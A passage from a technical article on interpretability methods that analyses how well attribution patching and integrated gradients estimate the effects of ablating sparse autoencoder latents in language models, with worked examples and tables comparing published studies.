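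Now suppose the latent inhibits the neuron, so that the neuron's input is 2 − f. At f = 6 the neuron is off and the slope is zero, so the estimate is zero, but removing the latent would turn the neuron on, with an output of 2. A latent that affects the answer only by holding neurons off could therefore get a score of zero. With a smooth activation function, the slope would be tiny rather than zero, and the estimate would still be far too small. Kramár and colleagues warn that saturated MLPs can cause strong underestimates in the same way as saturated attention.

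Zhang and Wang measured how much the estimate's error depends on where the edit is made. In most of these tests, they replaced one token of the prompt with a random one, patched each component separately, and compared the estimated effects on the log probability of the correct next token with the true effects. The table gives the median relative error.

| What they edited | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B | GPT-2 Small |
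|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's input | 35.2% | 35.4% | 32.8% |
| A neuron's output | 4.3% | 6.2% | not reported |
| An attention head's output | 4.1% | not reported | 5.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 45.4% | not reported | 42.1% |

Only the activation function separates a neuron's input from its output, so that function probably causes most of the error for neuron inputs. Ablating a latent is more like editing a neuron's output, because it adds a vector to the residual stream without passing through a nonlinearity at its own site. This is a reason to expect good estimates for latents, which a later section checks against measurements.

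Multiplication causes a different kind of error. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input X = 3 determines both a query, 4X = 12, and a key, 5X = 15. The attention score is their product, 180. Setting X to zero lowers the score by 180, but the estimated drop is 360. The gradient adds the effect through the query, with the key held at 15, to the effect through the key, with the query held at 12, but both actually drop to zero together. Because the score is 20X², the second-order term ½δᵀHδ is +180, which accounts for the entire error, and the remainder is zero.

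It is unclear how often this doubling affects latents. A query and a key usually come from different tokens, so ablating a latent at one token typically changes only one of them, while ablating it at every token changes both. Many newer models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3, also have gated MLPs, which multiply two numbers computed from the same token's vector, so the error can arise even when the latent is ablated at a single token. In either case, the error is smaller if most of each value being multiplied comes from something other than the latent.

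### The choice of metric

The metric itself can be curved. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, and a latent with activation 6 feeds straight into the difference between their logits, which is f − 2. The probability of the favoured answer is then s(f − 2), the function in the worked example. The estimates for zero ablation depend heavily on what the researcher measures:

| Metric | True effect | Estimate |
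|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −6.000 | −6.000 |
| Probability | −0.863 | −0.106 |
| Log probability | −2.109 | −0.108 |

Gradient estimates are no more accurate for the log probability than for the probability, because the log probability also flattens out when the model is confident. For unlikely answers, the log probability is close to linear in the logit.

In practice, the metric seems to matter less than this table suggests. Zhang and Wang compared five metrics on 128 neuron inputs in the last layer of Pythia-410M. The error was 33% for a raw logit, 39% for the logit difference, and 41% each for the probability, the log probability and the cross-entropy loss, with margins of five to six points either way. They attribute the close agreement among the last three to their edits being small enough that all three metrics were nearly linear. Kramár and colleagues also found that changing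 the metric did not affect their rankings much. The logit difference still looks safer when the model starts out confident and the edit is large.

Attribution patching doesn't work with one popular metric, the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's output distribution is from the original one. The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the original run is at a minimum, where, as Syed and colleagues note, every gradient is zero. Attribution patching would therefore give every latent a score of zero, whatever its true effect, because the whole effect would be in the terms that the method drops.

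### Paths that cancel

Kramár and colleagues describe another common source of false negatives, which can occur without saturation. A latent can affect the metric directly, through its contribution to the final residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Its total effect is the sum of the two.

Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true effect is +1. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = +0.1, a tenth of the true effect. If it understates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 8.1 = +1.9. Cancellation magnifies errors in both directions, but a researcher who ablates the top-ranked latents will catch the overestimates and miss the underestimates.

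To check this explanation, Kramár and colleagues took three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects had been badly underestimated and compared each neuron's direct effect with its total effect. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, so the indirect paths must have offset much of it. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of less than 10% in the indirect part is enough to bring the estimate to zero. The third neuron had no direct effect, so the ratio can't show whether cancellation caused the underestimate. But its estimate also improved a lot when they blocked the gradient at one layer at a time to disrupt possible cancellations.

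This kind of failure depends on a close balance, which changes from prompt to prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that it matters less when they average the absolute values of the estimates over many prompts. Averaging may help less with saturation if a head attends just as strongly to the same kind of token on every prompt.

Nanda describes a case in which cancellation causes a false positive instead, because later heads in GPT-2 Small compensate for an edited head. When the head's output is fully replaced, the lost contribution and the compensation roughly cancel, so the true effect is small. But the compensation is strongly nonlinear, so an estimate based on the slope at the starting point can be large, possibly with the wrong sign. Nanda partly welcomes this error because it draws attention to a head that the model does use but that a true ablation would make look unimportant.

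### Curvature in the rest of the network

The nonlinearity nearest to the edit is a poor predictor of the error. For a neuron with input z and activation function φ, its local curvature φ″(z) predicts an error of ½φ″(z)δ² when the edit changes z by δ. Zhang and Wang compared φ″(z) with the curvature of the metric as a function of z, which depends on the whole network from that neuron onwards. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature raised the error above 750%, far worse than with no correction.

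They conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, and not from the nonlinearity at the edited component. For neuron inputs this seems too strong. Write h = φ(z) for the neuron's output. The chain rule gives

d²m/dz² = (dm/dh) φ″(z) + (d²m/dh²) φ′(z)²

The left-hand side is the network's curvature. Even if everything after the neuron were linear, this curvature would equal φ″(z) times the downstream slope dm/dh, which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. The local prediction leaves out this slope, so a weak correlation is not very surprising. The error drops from about 35% for a neuron's input to about 5% for its output, which also suggests that the local function matters a great deal.

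Nobody can tell how wrong an estimate is without information about the whole path from the edit to the metric, which Zhang and Wang's proposed correction uses. This is even clearer for latents, since all the curvature in vⱼᵀHvⱼ comes from later layers. A researcher can see from the SAE that an edit is large, but not whether the metric curves in that direction.

### A measured curve

Syed and colleagues traced one of these curves in a small language model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Across all the edges (connections between components) they scored, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they interpreted as a sign that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

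That reading is doubtful because, with a correlation this weak, the slope depends on which quantity is predicted from the other. The slopes of the two ordinary least-squares fits multiply to R², so dividing the R² of 0.27 by the slope of 0.531 gives a slope of about 0.51 for the fit in the other direction. By the same reasoning, that slope would mean the estimates are about half as large as the true effects.

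The evidence from individual edges is clearer. Syed and colleagues took one badly overestimated edge and gradually moved its activation from the original value to the replacement, recording the difference between the answers' logits. The resulting curve is concave, rising fastest at the start and ending only slightly higher than it began. The estimate follows the tangent line, which keeps rising at the initial rate, so it has the right sign but is much too large, as with the steep starting point in the worked example. It was odd that the metric rose at all, since the replacement came from a prompt that should have made the correct answer less likely.

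Two other outliers had similar curves. All three edges start at the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens and their positions. Syed and colleagues suggest that the curve bends because a mixture of two embeddings is an input the model never receives in ordinary use. Nanda expects attribution patching to do very badly at the embeddings because tokens are discrete and have no natural halfway point between them. Latents may be less prone to this problem, since their activations already take a range of values in ordinary text.

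## What does averaging gradients along a path fix?

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the gradient at the original activation differs from the gradients along the path to its replacement. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at several points along that path and multiplies the average by the change in the activation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan devised the method in 2017 to attribute a network's output to its inputs, and researchers later applied it to activations inside the network.

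### One latent moving alone

Let m(f) be the metric as a function of one latent's activation, with everything else at the site held fixed. For a change from fⱼ to r, the integrated gradient is

(r − fⱼ) ∫₀¹ m′(fⱼ + t(r − fⱼ)) dt

where t runs from 0 at the original activation to 1 at the replacement. This is exactly the true effect. Define g(t) = m(fⱼ + t(r − fⱼ)). Then

g′(t) = (r − fⱼ) m′(fⱼ + t(r − fⱼ))

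∫₀¹ g′(t) dt = g(1) − g(0) = m(r) − m(fⱼ)

The second line is the fundamental theorem of calculus. The small changes along the path add up to the total change, a property researchers call completeness. It holds however sharply the metric curves, as long as the metric doesn't jump.

Completeness fixes the failures in the previous section that came from curvature. For the attention score 20X², where attribution patching predicted twice the true drop, the slope falls steadily from 120 to 0 as X goes from 3 to 0, so its average is 60, and 60 × 3 gives the correct drop of 180. For the latent that got a score of zero because it held a ReLU neuron off, the slope is −1 over the last third of the path and 0 before that, so the average is −1/3, and multiplying by −6 gives the correct effect of +2.

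### How many steps

In practice a researcher can compute the gradient at only a finite number of points. Marks and colleagues use N = 10 and the formula

estimate = (r − fⱼ) × (1/N) Σ m′(αfⱼ + (1 − α)r)

where α takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, … 0.9. The factor 1/N turns the sum into an average. An early version of the paper by Marks and colleagues printed the formula without it, and the published version includes it. Omitting it would make every score ten times too large. The ranking would stay the same, but many more latents would pass a fixed threshold.

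For the logistic metric s(f − 2) under zero ablation, if the original activation is 6, the ten points are 0, 0.6, 1.2 and so on up to 5.4. The average slope at these points is 0.148, which gives an estimate of −0.886. The true effect is −0.863.

| Activation f | True effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.150 | −0.197 | −0.145 |
| 2 | −0.381 | −0.500 | −0.366 |
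| 3 | −0.612 | −0.590 | −0.597 |
| 4 | −0.762 | −0.420 | −0.759 |
| 6 | −0.863 | −0.106 | −0.886 |
| 8 | −0.878 | −0.020 | −0.915 |

All the ten-step estimates are within 5% of the true effect, and they rank the activations in the right order.

Most of the remaining error comes from the placement of the grid points. The grid includes the replacement (α = 0) but not the original activation (α = 1). At f = 6, this means it includes the fairly steep slope at zero but omits the flat one at 6, which makes the estimate slightly too large. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves this error. Moving the same ten points to the midpoints of their intervals works much better, giving an estimate of −0.864.

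Ten steps can still miss a sudden change. If the metric were s(20(f − 2)), nearly all of it would change between f = 1.8 and f = 2.2. The true effect of ablating a latent with activation 6 would be −1.000, but the estimate would be −0.216 because the points at 1.8 and 2.4 fall on either side of the steepest part. A researcher can detect this by repeating the calculation with more steps and checking whether the scores change.

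### The cost of moving one latent at a time

The exact result applies only when a latent moves alone, and in that case integrated gradients always takes more compute than measuring the effect directly. The researcher has to run the model forwards and backwards with the latent at each intermediate value, so ten steps take about as much compute as 30 forward passes. Measuring the true effect takes one forward pass, with the latent at its replacement value.

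*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) mean-ablated each of the six layers of Pythia-70M in turn, using eight passages of 128 tokens, and compared the changes in loss with gradient-based estimates. Attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.05 with the true effects and were 10 to 100 times too small. With integrated gradients over 32 points, the correlation was 0.98.

The agreement in the second figure is expected, because McCann moved only the ablated layer and left the others at their original values. In that setup, completeness guarantees a match except for the error from using a finite number of steps. McCann notes this and treats the agreement as a check on the numerical method. The same comparison on a two-layer model trained to track nested brackets gave correlations above 0.9995 for integrated gradients in all five training runs. For attribution patching, the correlations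 ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and three of the five were negative.

According to McCann, attribution patching fails because the gradient of the loss is small and noisy once a model has finished training. There is a good argument for this when a whole layer is ablated. At the end of training, no small change to the weights should alter the average loss much, including shrinking all of a layer's output weights and biases by 1%. Zero-ablating the layer shrinks them by 100%, and attribution patching just scales up the first-order effect of the small change, so it predicts almost no effect. The argument extends to mean ablation because shifting the layer's output by a constant is also a change to its biases.

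None of this applies to a single latent's effect on the logit difference between two chosen answers, because training did not minimise that difference. The Pythia-70M result also covers only six layers, and ablating a whole layer is a far larger edit than removing a latent. The result gives good reason to distrust attribution patching for whole layers when the metric is the training loss, but only weak reason to distrust it for latents.

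### Moving all the latents at a site together

Researchers reduce the computation needed for integrated gradients by moving all the latents at a site toward their replacement values together. At each step, every latent has moved the same fraction of the way, and one backward pass computes the gradients for all of them. A latent's score is its own change in activation times its average gradient along this joint path.

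When several latents change together along the path, completeness applies to the sum of the scores, which equals the effect of replacing everything that changed. Each latent's score is its share of that total, and this share can be very different from the effect of ablating the latent alone.

Suppose two redundant latents have activations a = b = 6 and the metric is s(a + b − 2), which starts at almost exactly 1. Ablating either latent alone lowers the metric to s(4) = 0.982, an effect of −0.018, while ablating both lowers it to s(−2) = 0.119, an effect of −0.881. Averaging gradients along the joint path attributes half of that joint effect, or −0.440, to each latent.

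The opposite happens when the latents are useful only in combination. Suppose the metric is the product ab, with a = 2 and b = 3. Removing either latent, or both, takes the metric from 6 to 0. The joint path splits this drop of 6 between the two latents.

| Metric | True effect of ablating a alone | Attribution patching | Joint path |
|---|---|---|---|
| s(a + b − 2), a = b = 6 | −0.018 | −0.0003 | −0.440 |
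| ab, a = 2, b = 3 | −6 | −6 | −3 |

In the second row, attribution patching is exactly right and integrated gradients is off by a factor of two, so averaging more gradients doesn't always bring the estimate closer to the effect of a single ablation.

Which score is more useful depends on the aim. For predicting the effect of ablating a single latent, the joint path is misleading for the redundant pair. Someone who ablated each of the top-ranked latents separately would dismiss both as false alarms. For choosing the nodes of a circuit, −0.440 may be the better score, because researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it at the same time, and leaving out both redundant latents would destroy the behaviour. With a threshold of 0.1, which Marks and colleagues use for several of their Pythia-70M circuits, a researcher selecting latents by exact single ablations would leave out both,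 while one using the joint path would keep them.

Marks and colleagues do not explicitly say which path they use. Their formula is written for one node and, read literally, moves only that node. But they also explain that the calculation can run in parallel for any number of nodes that don't depend on each other, so the extra compute grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network. If each latent moved alone, the compute would also grow with the number of latents. This suggests they use the joint path, and the SAE error term presumably moves along with the latents because it is a node at the same site.

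If so, their scores estimate shares of a joint effect, although they define their target as the effect of changing a single node. With a contrasting prompt, the joint path runs in a straight line from the activation vector on one prompt to the activation vector on the other. Under zero ablation, it ends where only the SAE's bias remains. Ending there could distort the scores at a residual stream site, because later layers rescale the stream before using it. A small change turns a short vector more than a long one, so the gradients near the end of the path can be much larger than the rest and dominate the average.

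### Steps times depth

The joint path needs a separate set of runs for each site, unless the sites are parallel and neither feeds into the other. For example, if one run set the latents and error terms at both layers 3 and 4 to their halfway values, the values at layer 4 would overwrite the residual stream there, and nothing done at layer 3 could reach the output.

The number of forward passes is the number of steps times the number of sites in the longest chain, and the number of backward passes is the same. Marks and colleagues place SAEs on Pythia-70M's embeddings and, in each of its six layers, on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Attention and MLP work in parallel in this model, so the longest chain includes only one of them per layer. It has 13 sites, and ten steps require 130 passes in each direction. In Gemma-2-2B, the MLP's input includes the attention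 output, so the chain includes all three sites in each of the 26 layers. It has 78 sites, and ten steps require 780 passes in each direction.

This still takes far less time than ablating every latent. In the earlier example of one SAE per layer, a 100-token prompt and 20 milliseconds per forward pass, the ablations took 52 minutes. The joint path would take about 16 seconds, and attribution patching about 0.06 seconds.

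In the early version of their paper, Marks and colleagues say integrated gradients was practical because their models were small. They had then applied the method only to Pythia-70M. The published version extends it to Gemma-2-2B, which is roughly thirty times larger. The extra computation matters most when a researcher wants to score thousands of prompts, or when a model has many more layers. Marks and colleagues accepted it because integrated gradients was clearly more accurate at the earliest sites, as the next section discusses.

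### Moving the input instead

A third kind of path avoids the factor for depth. Hanna and colleagues introduced it in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They designed it for connections between components, but it works the same way for nodes.

The method blends the embeddings of two prompts. A blend might be 80% "The teacher" and 20% "The teachers", then 60% and 40%, and so on. The researcher runs the model forwards and backwards on each blend, and every component in every layer gets a gradient from the same pass. A latent's score is the difference between its activations on the two original prompts, multiplied by its average gradient over the blends:

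score = (f on the second prompt − f on the first) × (1/N) Σ ∂m/∂f on blend k

Ten blends take ten forward and backward passes, whether the model has 6 layers or 60. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes this version as "EAP-IG-inputs", alongside "EAP-IG-activations", which repeats the interpolation for each layer. Avoiding that repetition makes EAP-IG-inputs practical at larger scales. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to score attention heads, MLP blocks and hundreds of thousands of neurons in models with two to four billion parameters, on 1,000 examples for each of six tasks.

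However, completeness no longer holds at the latents. The embeddings move in a straight line, but the earlier layers are nonlinear, so a latent's contribution to the residual stream may hardly change for most of the path and then change all at once. Multiplying the average gradient by the total change assumes that the contribution changes steadily. Suppose that in the logistic example the earlier layers keep the latent's contribution at 6 for half of the blends and at 0 for the other half. The method then samples only the slopes at the two ends, 0.018 and 0.105, and estimates the effect as −0.368, less than half of the true −0.863. This is still much closer than attribution patching's estimate of −0.106.

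Every other latent in the model also changes with the input, so redundant latents share credit here too, including latents at different layers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that the method also needs a second prompt whose tokens line up with the first. In this form, it therefore can't be used on ordinary running text, which has no contrasting prompt.

Hanna and colleagues wanted to fix the problem of zero gradients, such as those of the KL divergence on the original prompt. On a blended prompt, the output differs from the original, so the gradient is generally not zero and the scores are informative. Researchers often use the KL divergence to judge how well a finished circuit reproduces the model's output, and *Beyond Patching* notes that EAP-IG lets them use the same measure to choose the circuit.

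A variant that needs even less computation averages the gradients from only the two original prompts, without the blends. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses this variant to find where a model processes a particular attribute of a prompt, and evaluates SAEs there. The paper cites a finding by Hanna and colleagues that the variant performs about as well as the full method when the two prompts differ only in a small and causally specific way. Two gradients are enough if the slope changes at a steady rate, as it does for the attention score 20X², but not if most of the change happens in the middle of the path, as it does for the logistic curve, where averaging the gradients at the two ends gives −0.368 again.

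### Matching the path to the ablation

Every path runs between two end points, and choosing the end point means choosing between zero, mean and counterfactual ablation. The most direct test of how much this choice matters uses a model of a fruit fly's visual system. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studies a recurrent network whose wiring follows the fly's anatomy. The network has 604 classes of connection, few enough to ablate each one and measure its true effect. Dhawan did this for ten trained versions of the network and two responses to moving stripes, then compared the results with gradient estimates.

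The true effects in this table come from mean ablation, with the means computed on separate stimuli. Half of the estimates assume zero ablation and half assume mean ablation. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the 20 most important scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the rest.

| Estimate | Ablation it assumes | Rank correlation over all 604 | AUROC for the top 20 | Top 20 correctly found |
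|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Zero | 0.13 | 0.933 | 9.7 |
| First-order | Mean | 0.87 | 0.970 | 13.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | 0.06 | 0.918 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Mean | 0.48 | 0.947 | 10.1 |

Matching the estimate to the ablation made a large difference to the agreement over all connections, but a much smaller difference to finding the most important ones. Dhawan concludes that these methods find important connections whichever ablation they assume, but that the sizes of their estimates are meaningful only for the ablation they were built for. The correlation in the table compares orderings, so it is indirect evidence about sizes. Matching improved the ordering of important connections as well as negligible ones, raising the first-order correlation from 0.13 to 0.78 among connections whose true effects ranked in the top 100.

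Integrated gradients did worse than the first-order estimate in this test, even when both assumed the right ablation. Dhawan's integrated gradients scaled all 604 connections together along a joint path, while the true effects came from changing one connection at a time. This mismatch could account for part of the gap. A recurrent network contains many chains of connections. If a signal passes through three connections in a row, it is proportional to the product of their strengths, so removing any one removes the whole signal. The first-order estimate gives each connection the full effect, but the joint path gives each a third, as with the product ab.

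Latents at a single site of a language model do not feed into one another, so they form no chains of this kind, and the joint path should cause less error there. They can still be redundant, or a later layer can multiply them together. The input path changes latents at every layer together, and chains from one layer to the next are normal.

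## How close are the estimates to real latent ablations?

Gradient estimates for single latents usually have the right sign. Their sizes are very accurate in some models but match the true effects only loosely in others. Most of the evidence comes from three studies that compared estimated effects with those measured by rerunning the model.

### Every layer of a very small model

Marks and colleagues plotted estimated effects against exact effects across the layers of Pythia-70M. They used 30 prompts in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model should prefer "does" to "do". Each effect is the result of replacing one latent or SAE error term, at one token, with its value from a prompt whose subject differs in grammatical number.

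Attribution patching was accurate at most sites, with some underestimates, but it clearly underestimated the effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients came much closer there. Marks and colleagues published scatter plots but no correlation or average error, so their conclusion is hard to compare with the numbers from later studies.

Marks and colleagues seem to use the joint path, where latents sharing credit could move the estimates away from the single-latent effects. Because the estimates still improved, any error from this sharing must have been smaller than the error that the averaging removed.

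The failure at the first MLP may be due to how few latents are active there. The SAE on that MLP averages 5 active latents per token, compared with 69 to 160 for the later MLPs, so changing one latent changes a large part of the vector. But this doesn't explain the failure in the early residual stream, because the SAE on the first layer's residual stream has 59 active latents per token, about as many as most of the later ones. The longer path from an early edit to the metric may matter more there.

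### Single latents in four models

Guo and colleagues ran a much larger check, with about 43,000 ablations in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had an SAE on the residual stream at one layer. The prompts came from seven to nine tasks per model, including recalling countries' capitals and languages, completing "John gave the bag to", and simple arithmetic.

For each task, they tested the latents that had passed a statistical screen comparing activations with answers. They set one latent at a time to zero at every token except the first, held the SAE error term fixed, and measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer. They report each change in standard deviations of that log probability within the task.

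They compared the gradient estimate with a prediction from a probe, here a linear regression of the answer's log probability on the latent's strength at the prompt's last token. Multiplying the probe's slope by the change in strength predicts the effect without gradients. They also tried replacing the prompt's own gradient with the average gradient over similar prompts.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
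|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablations | 1,795 | 10,727 | 29,180 | 1,782 |
| Mean absolute error, own gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Mean absolute error, average gradient | 0.054 | 0.115 | 0.091 | 0.032 |
| Mean absolute error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correct sign, own gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with true effects, own gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
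| Correlation with true effects, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The sign rows exclude ablations that have no effect. The probe does worse than chance on signs because it reads only the last token. If a latent is active earlier in the prompt but not at the end, the probe predicts a change of exactly zero, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong sign. The gap between the probe's 17–35% and the gradient's 91–97% is therefore partly due to the probe missing most of the edit. The gap is good evidence against using such a probe to predict the effects of ablations, but only the gradient's own figures measure how accurate its estimates are.

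Those figures differ a lot between models. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates are close to the true effects. In the two Gemma models, a correlation of about 0.6 means a straight line fitted to the estimates would explain only about a third of the variance in the true effects. The signs are right nine times out of ten, so the errors must be mostly in the sizes of the estimates. A few badly misjudged large effects could produce this pattern, because they can lower the correlation a lot while barely changing the share of correct signs.

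The error rows fit this reading. Using the prompt's own gradient instead of an average one cut the error by about half in GPT-2 and by almost three quarters in Llama, but by only 16% and 10% in the Gemma models. Most of the Gemma error therefore doesn't come from using an average gradient. A likely source is that the gradient changes as the latent's activation is reduced to zero. It is unclear why the Gemma models are worse. Gated MLPs can't fully explain this, because Llama has them too.

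The mean absolute error is hard to interpret without knowing the typical size of a true effect. The prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" gives some idea of the scale. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd by the screening had a true effect of +0.201 in the same units, and the gradient estimate was +0.224. For the top-ranked latent, the true effect was +0.015 and the estimate was +0.012. The average error for Gemma-2-9B, 0.082, is about 40% of the larger true effect.

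Both estimates in the Turkish example are good, but Guo and colleagues chose the example for illustration. They required a task where latents chosen by gradient had larger effects than latents chosen by the screening, and only one task qualified.

The number of ablations also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 29,180 ablations in Gemma-2-9B involve at most 287 different latents, and the 1,782 in Llama involve at most 20. Llama's correlation of 0.97 could change considerably with a different set of 20 latents.

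### Steering further than an ablation goes

Guo and colleagues also tested the gradient by steering, which let them choose the step size. They added a latent's direction, multiplied by the step size, at the last token of the prompt, subtracted the same amount in a second run, and divided the difference between the two results by twice the step size. They then compared this measured slope with the gradient, averaging both over prompts.

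For steps of a quarter of a standard deviation of the latent's strength, the agreement was almost perfect, with an R² above 0.999 in every model. This is much weaker evidence about ablation than it seems. The steps were so small that they typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of one percent. Steering in both directions also cancels the largest source of error. If the metric has slope g and curvature h, a step of size s gives approximately

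m(s) = m(0) + gs + ½hs²

m(−s) = m(0) − gs + ½hs²

Subtracting the second line from the first and dividing by 2s gives exactly g for any h. An ablation moves the activation in only one direction, so its effect still includes the term ½hs².

The larger steps are more informative, though they benefit from the same cancellation. Guo and colleagues moved each latent by its maximum activation on the evaluation prompts, and then by five times as much. They said an estimate had broken down if it differed from the measured slope by more than half its own size.

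| Latents | Broken down at the maximum activation | Broken down at five times the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the statistical screening | 4–24% | 65–74% |
| Chosen for their large probe slopes | 7–15% | 39–60% |

At the maximum activation, the steering estimates still had the right sign for 93–98% of latents across the four models. Zero ablation never changes a latent by more than its maximum activation at any token, so it stays within the range where most of the steering estimates had the right sign. The gradient can't reliably predict the effect of steering a latent at five times its maximum, as researchers sometimes do to visibly change the model's writing.

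Picking out the single most influential latent is harder than getting most of the slopes roughly right. For 28 combinations of a model and a task with at least two screened latents, Guo and colleagues checked whether the latent with the largest estimate also had the largest measured slope. It did in all 28 when the step was one standard deviation, in 16 when the step was the maximum activation, and in 5 when it was five times the maximum. Choosing at random would succeed in about 3.

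Gradient estimates can identify influential latents even when they measure the size of each latent's effect poorly. Guo and colleagues used the gradients on one set of prompts to choose up to ten latents per task, then ablated them together on other prompts. The average effect was between 0.31 and 2.17 standard deviations, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.03 for latents chosen by their probe slopes. The largest effects were in Gemma-2-9B, where the correlation for single ablations was the lowest.

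The gradient's advantage over the original screening was less certain. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by the screening in three models, but smaller effects in Gemma-2-2B. The overall difference could be due to the choice of tasks.

### Correlations above 0.999

Zhang and Wang found the closest agreement, on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small. They used pretrained SAEs with 24,576 latents on the residual stream at layers 5 and 9, and compared the estimated and true effects of patching latents on 50 prompts with the names swapped.

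| | Layer 5 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents compared | 2,476 | 2,500 |
| Correlation with true effects | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.00005 | 0.00067 |

The counts average about 50 per prompt, so they probably refer to latent-prompt pairs rather than 2,500 different latents. Zhang and Wang included every latent whose true effect was larger than 0.00000001 in either direction. This threshold is so low that the sample probably includes many latents with almost no effect.

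A few large effects can dominate a correlation in such a sample. Suppose 1,000 latents include five with a true effect of +1 and five with −1, and the gradient estimates each at half its true size. The other 990 have effects of +0.001 or −0.001, and their estimates have the right size but random signs. The correlation is still 0.9998, even though every large effect is wrong by a factor of two and about half of the small ones have the wrong sign.

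Zhang and Wang's estimates are unlikely to be off by the same factor for every important latent, because curvature differs between latents. So the estimates are probably close for the latents that matter in this task. The correlation gives almost no information about the other latents. The mean absolute error would be more useful if Zhang and Wang had also reported the average size of the true effects. They attribute the larger error at layer 9 to more latents having large effects there.

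Guo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 for GPT-2, which leaves far more scatter than Zhang and Wang's 0.9996. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Zhang and Wang studied one task, while Guo and colleagues averaged the correlations from seven. Zhang and Wang also used counterfactual ablation, which often changes a latent less than zero ablation does.

Zhang and Wang's results for attention heads show that the error can depend on the replacement value, though neither value they tested was always more accurate. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2, the median error was 4.9% when the replacement came from another prompt (counterfactual patching) and 13.2% when it was zero. In Pythia-410M, zero gave the lower error, 9.4% compared with 13.3%. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the errors were similar, at 17.0% for counterfactual patching and 19.2% for zero. An accuracy figure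 from counterfactual patching therefore may not apply to zero ablation, even in the same model.

### Larger parts of the network

Researchers have made the same comparison for larger components and the connections between components. The results for latents compare well with some of these results but do not stand out against others.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", and patched the attention output of a whole layer from the original run into the run with the altered instruction. They measured the model's error in predicting a demonstrated movement.

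The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the true effects for GR00T, but only 0.089 for π0.5. Some of the worst estimates for π0.5 came from reversed directions, where the estimated effects were close to zero at four layers but the true effects were strongly negative. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they were not the only problem. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that researchers shouldn't assume attribution patching is reliable in one architecture because it was reliable in another.

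Syed and colleagues found an R² of 0.27 for edges in their documentation model, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. This isn't much lower than the correlations for single latents in the Gemma models, even though it is the usual example of attribution patching doing badly.

| What the researchers changed | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One latent, names swapped (Zhang and Wang) | GPT-2 Small | 0.9996–0.9999 |
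| One latent, set to zero (Guo and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 |
| One latent, set to zero (Guo and colleagues) | GPT-2 | 0.94 |
| One latent, set to zero (Guo and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 |
| One latent, set to zero (Guo and colleagues) | Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 |
| One edge between components (Syed and colleagues) | Documentation model | 0.52 |
| A layer's attention output (Wulff and Cangelosi) | GR00T N1.7 | 0.95 |
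| A layer's attention output (Wulff and Cangelosi) | π0.5 | 0.09 |
| A whole layer (McCann) | Pythia-70M | 0.05 |

These numbers come from different metrics and samples, so small differences between rows mean little. But the numbers vary widely between models, even when the researchers changed the same kind of component in the same way.

Zhang and Wang measured all their median errors with the same method, so these are easier to compare. For attention heads, the median error was roughly 4% to 7% in four models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B (5.4%) and Gemma-2-2B (7.4%). For the output of a whole MLP block in Qwen, the median error was 45.6%, about the same as for the whole residual stream in Pythia-410M and GPT-2.

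A median can also hide errors in the components that matter most. Zhang and Wang also measured the error for the five heads with the largest true effects on each prompt of a factual recall task. It averaged 69% of the range of true effects in Pythia-410M and 52% in Gemma-2-2B. Most heads have little effect, and the gradient estimates those small effects well. If latents follow the same pattern, an average over thousands of them will understate the error for the few that end up in a circuit.

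### Are latents easier because the edits are small?

The usual explanation for good results on latents is that removing one latent is a small edit. The error formula partly supports this, since halving an edit should halve the percentage error when the second-order term dominates the error.

Guo and colleagues tested this scaling by ablating each task's selected latents together, then repeating the ablation at reduced strength. In all four models, the error fell roughly with the square of the edit's size, as the theory predicts for edits in a fixed direction. The exponent was between 1.5 and 2.5, so halving the edit cut the absolute error by a factor of about 3 to 6.

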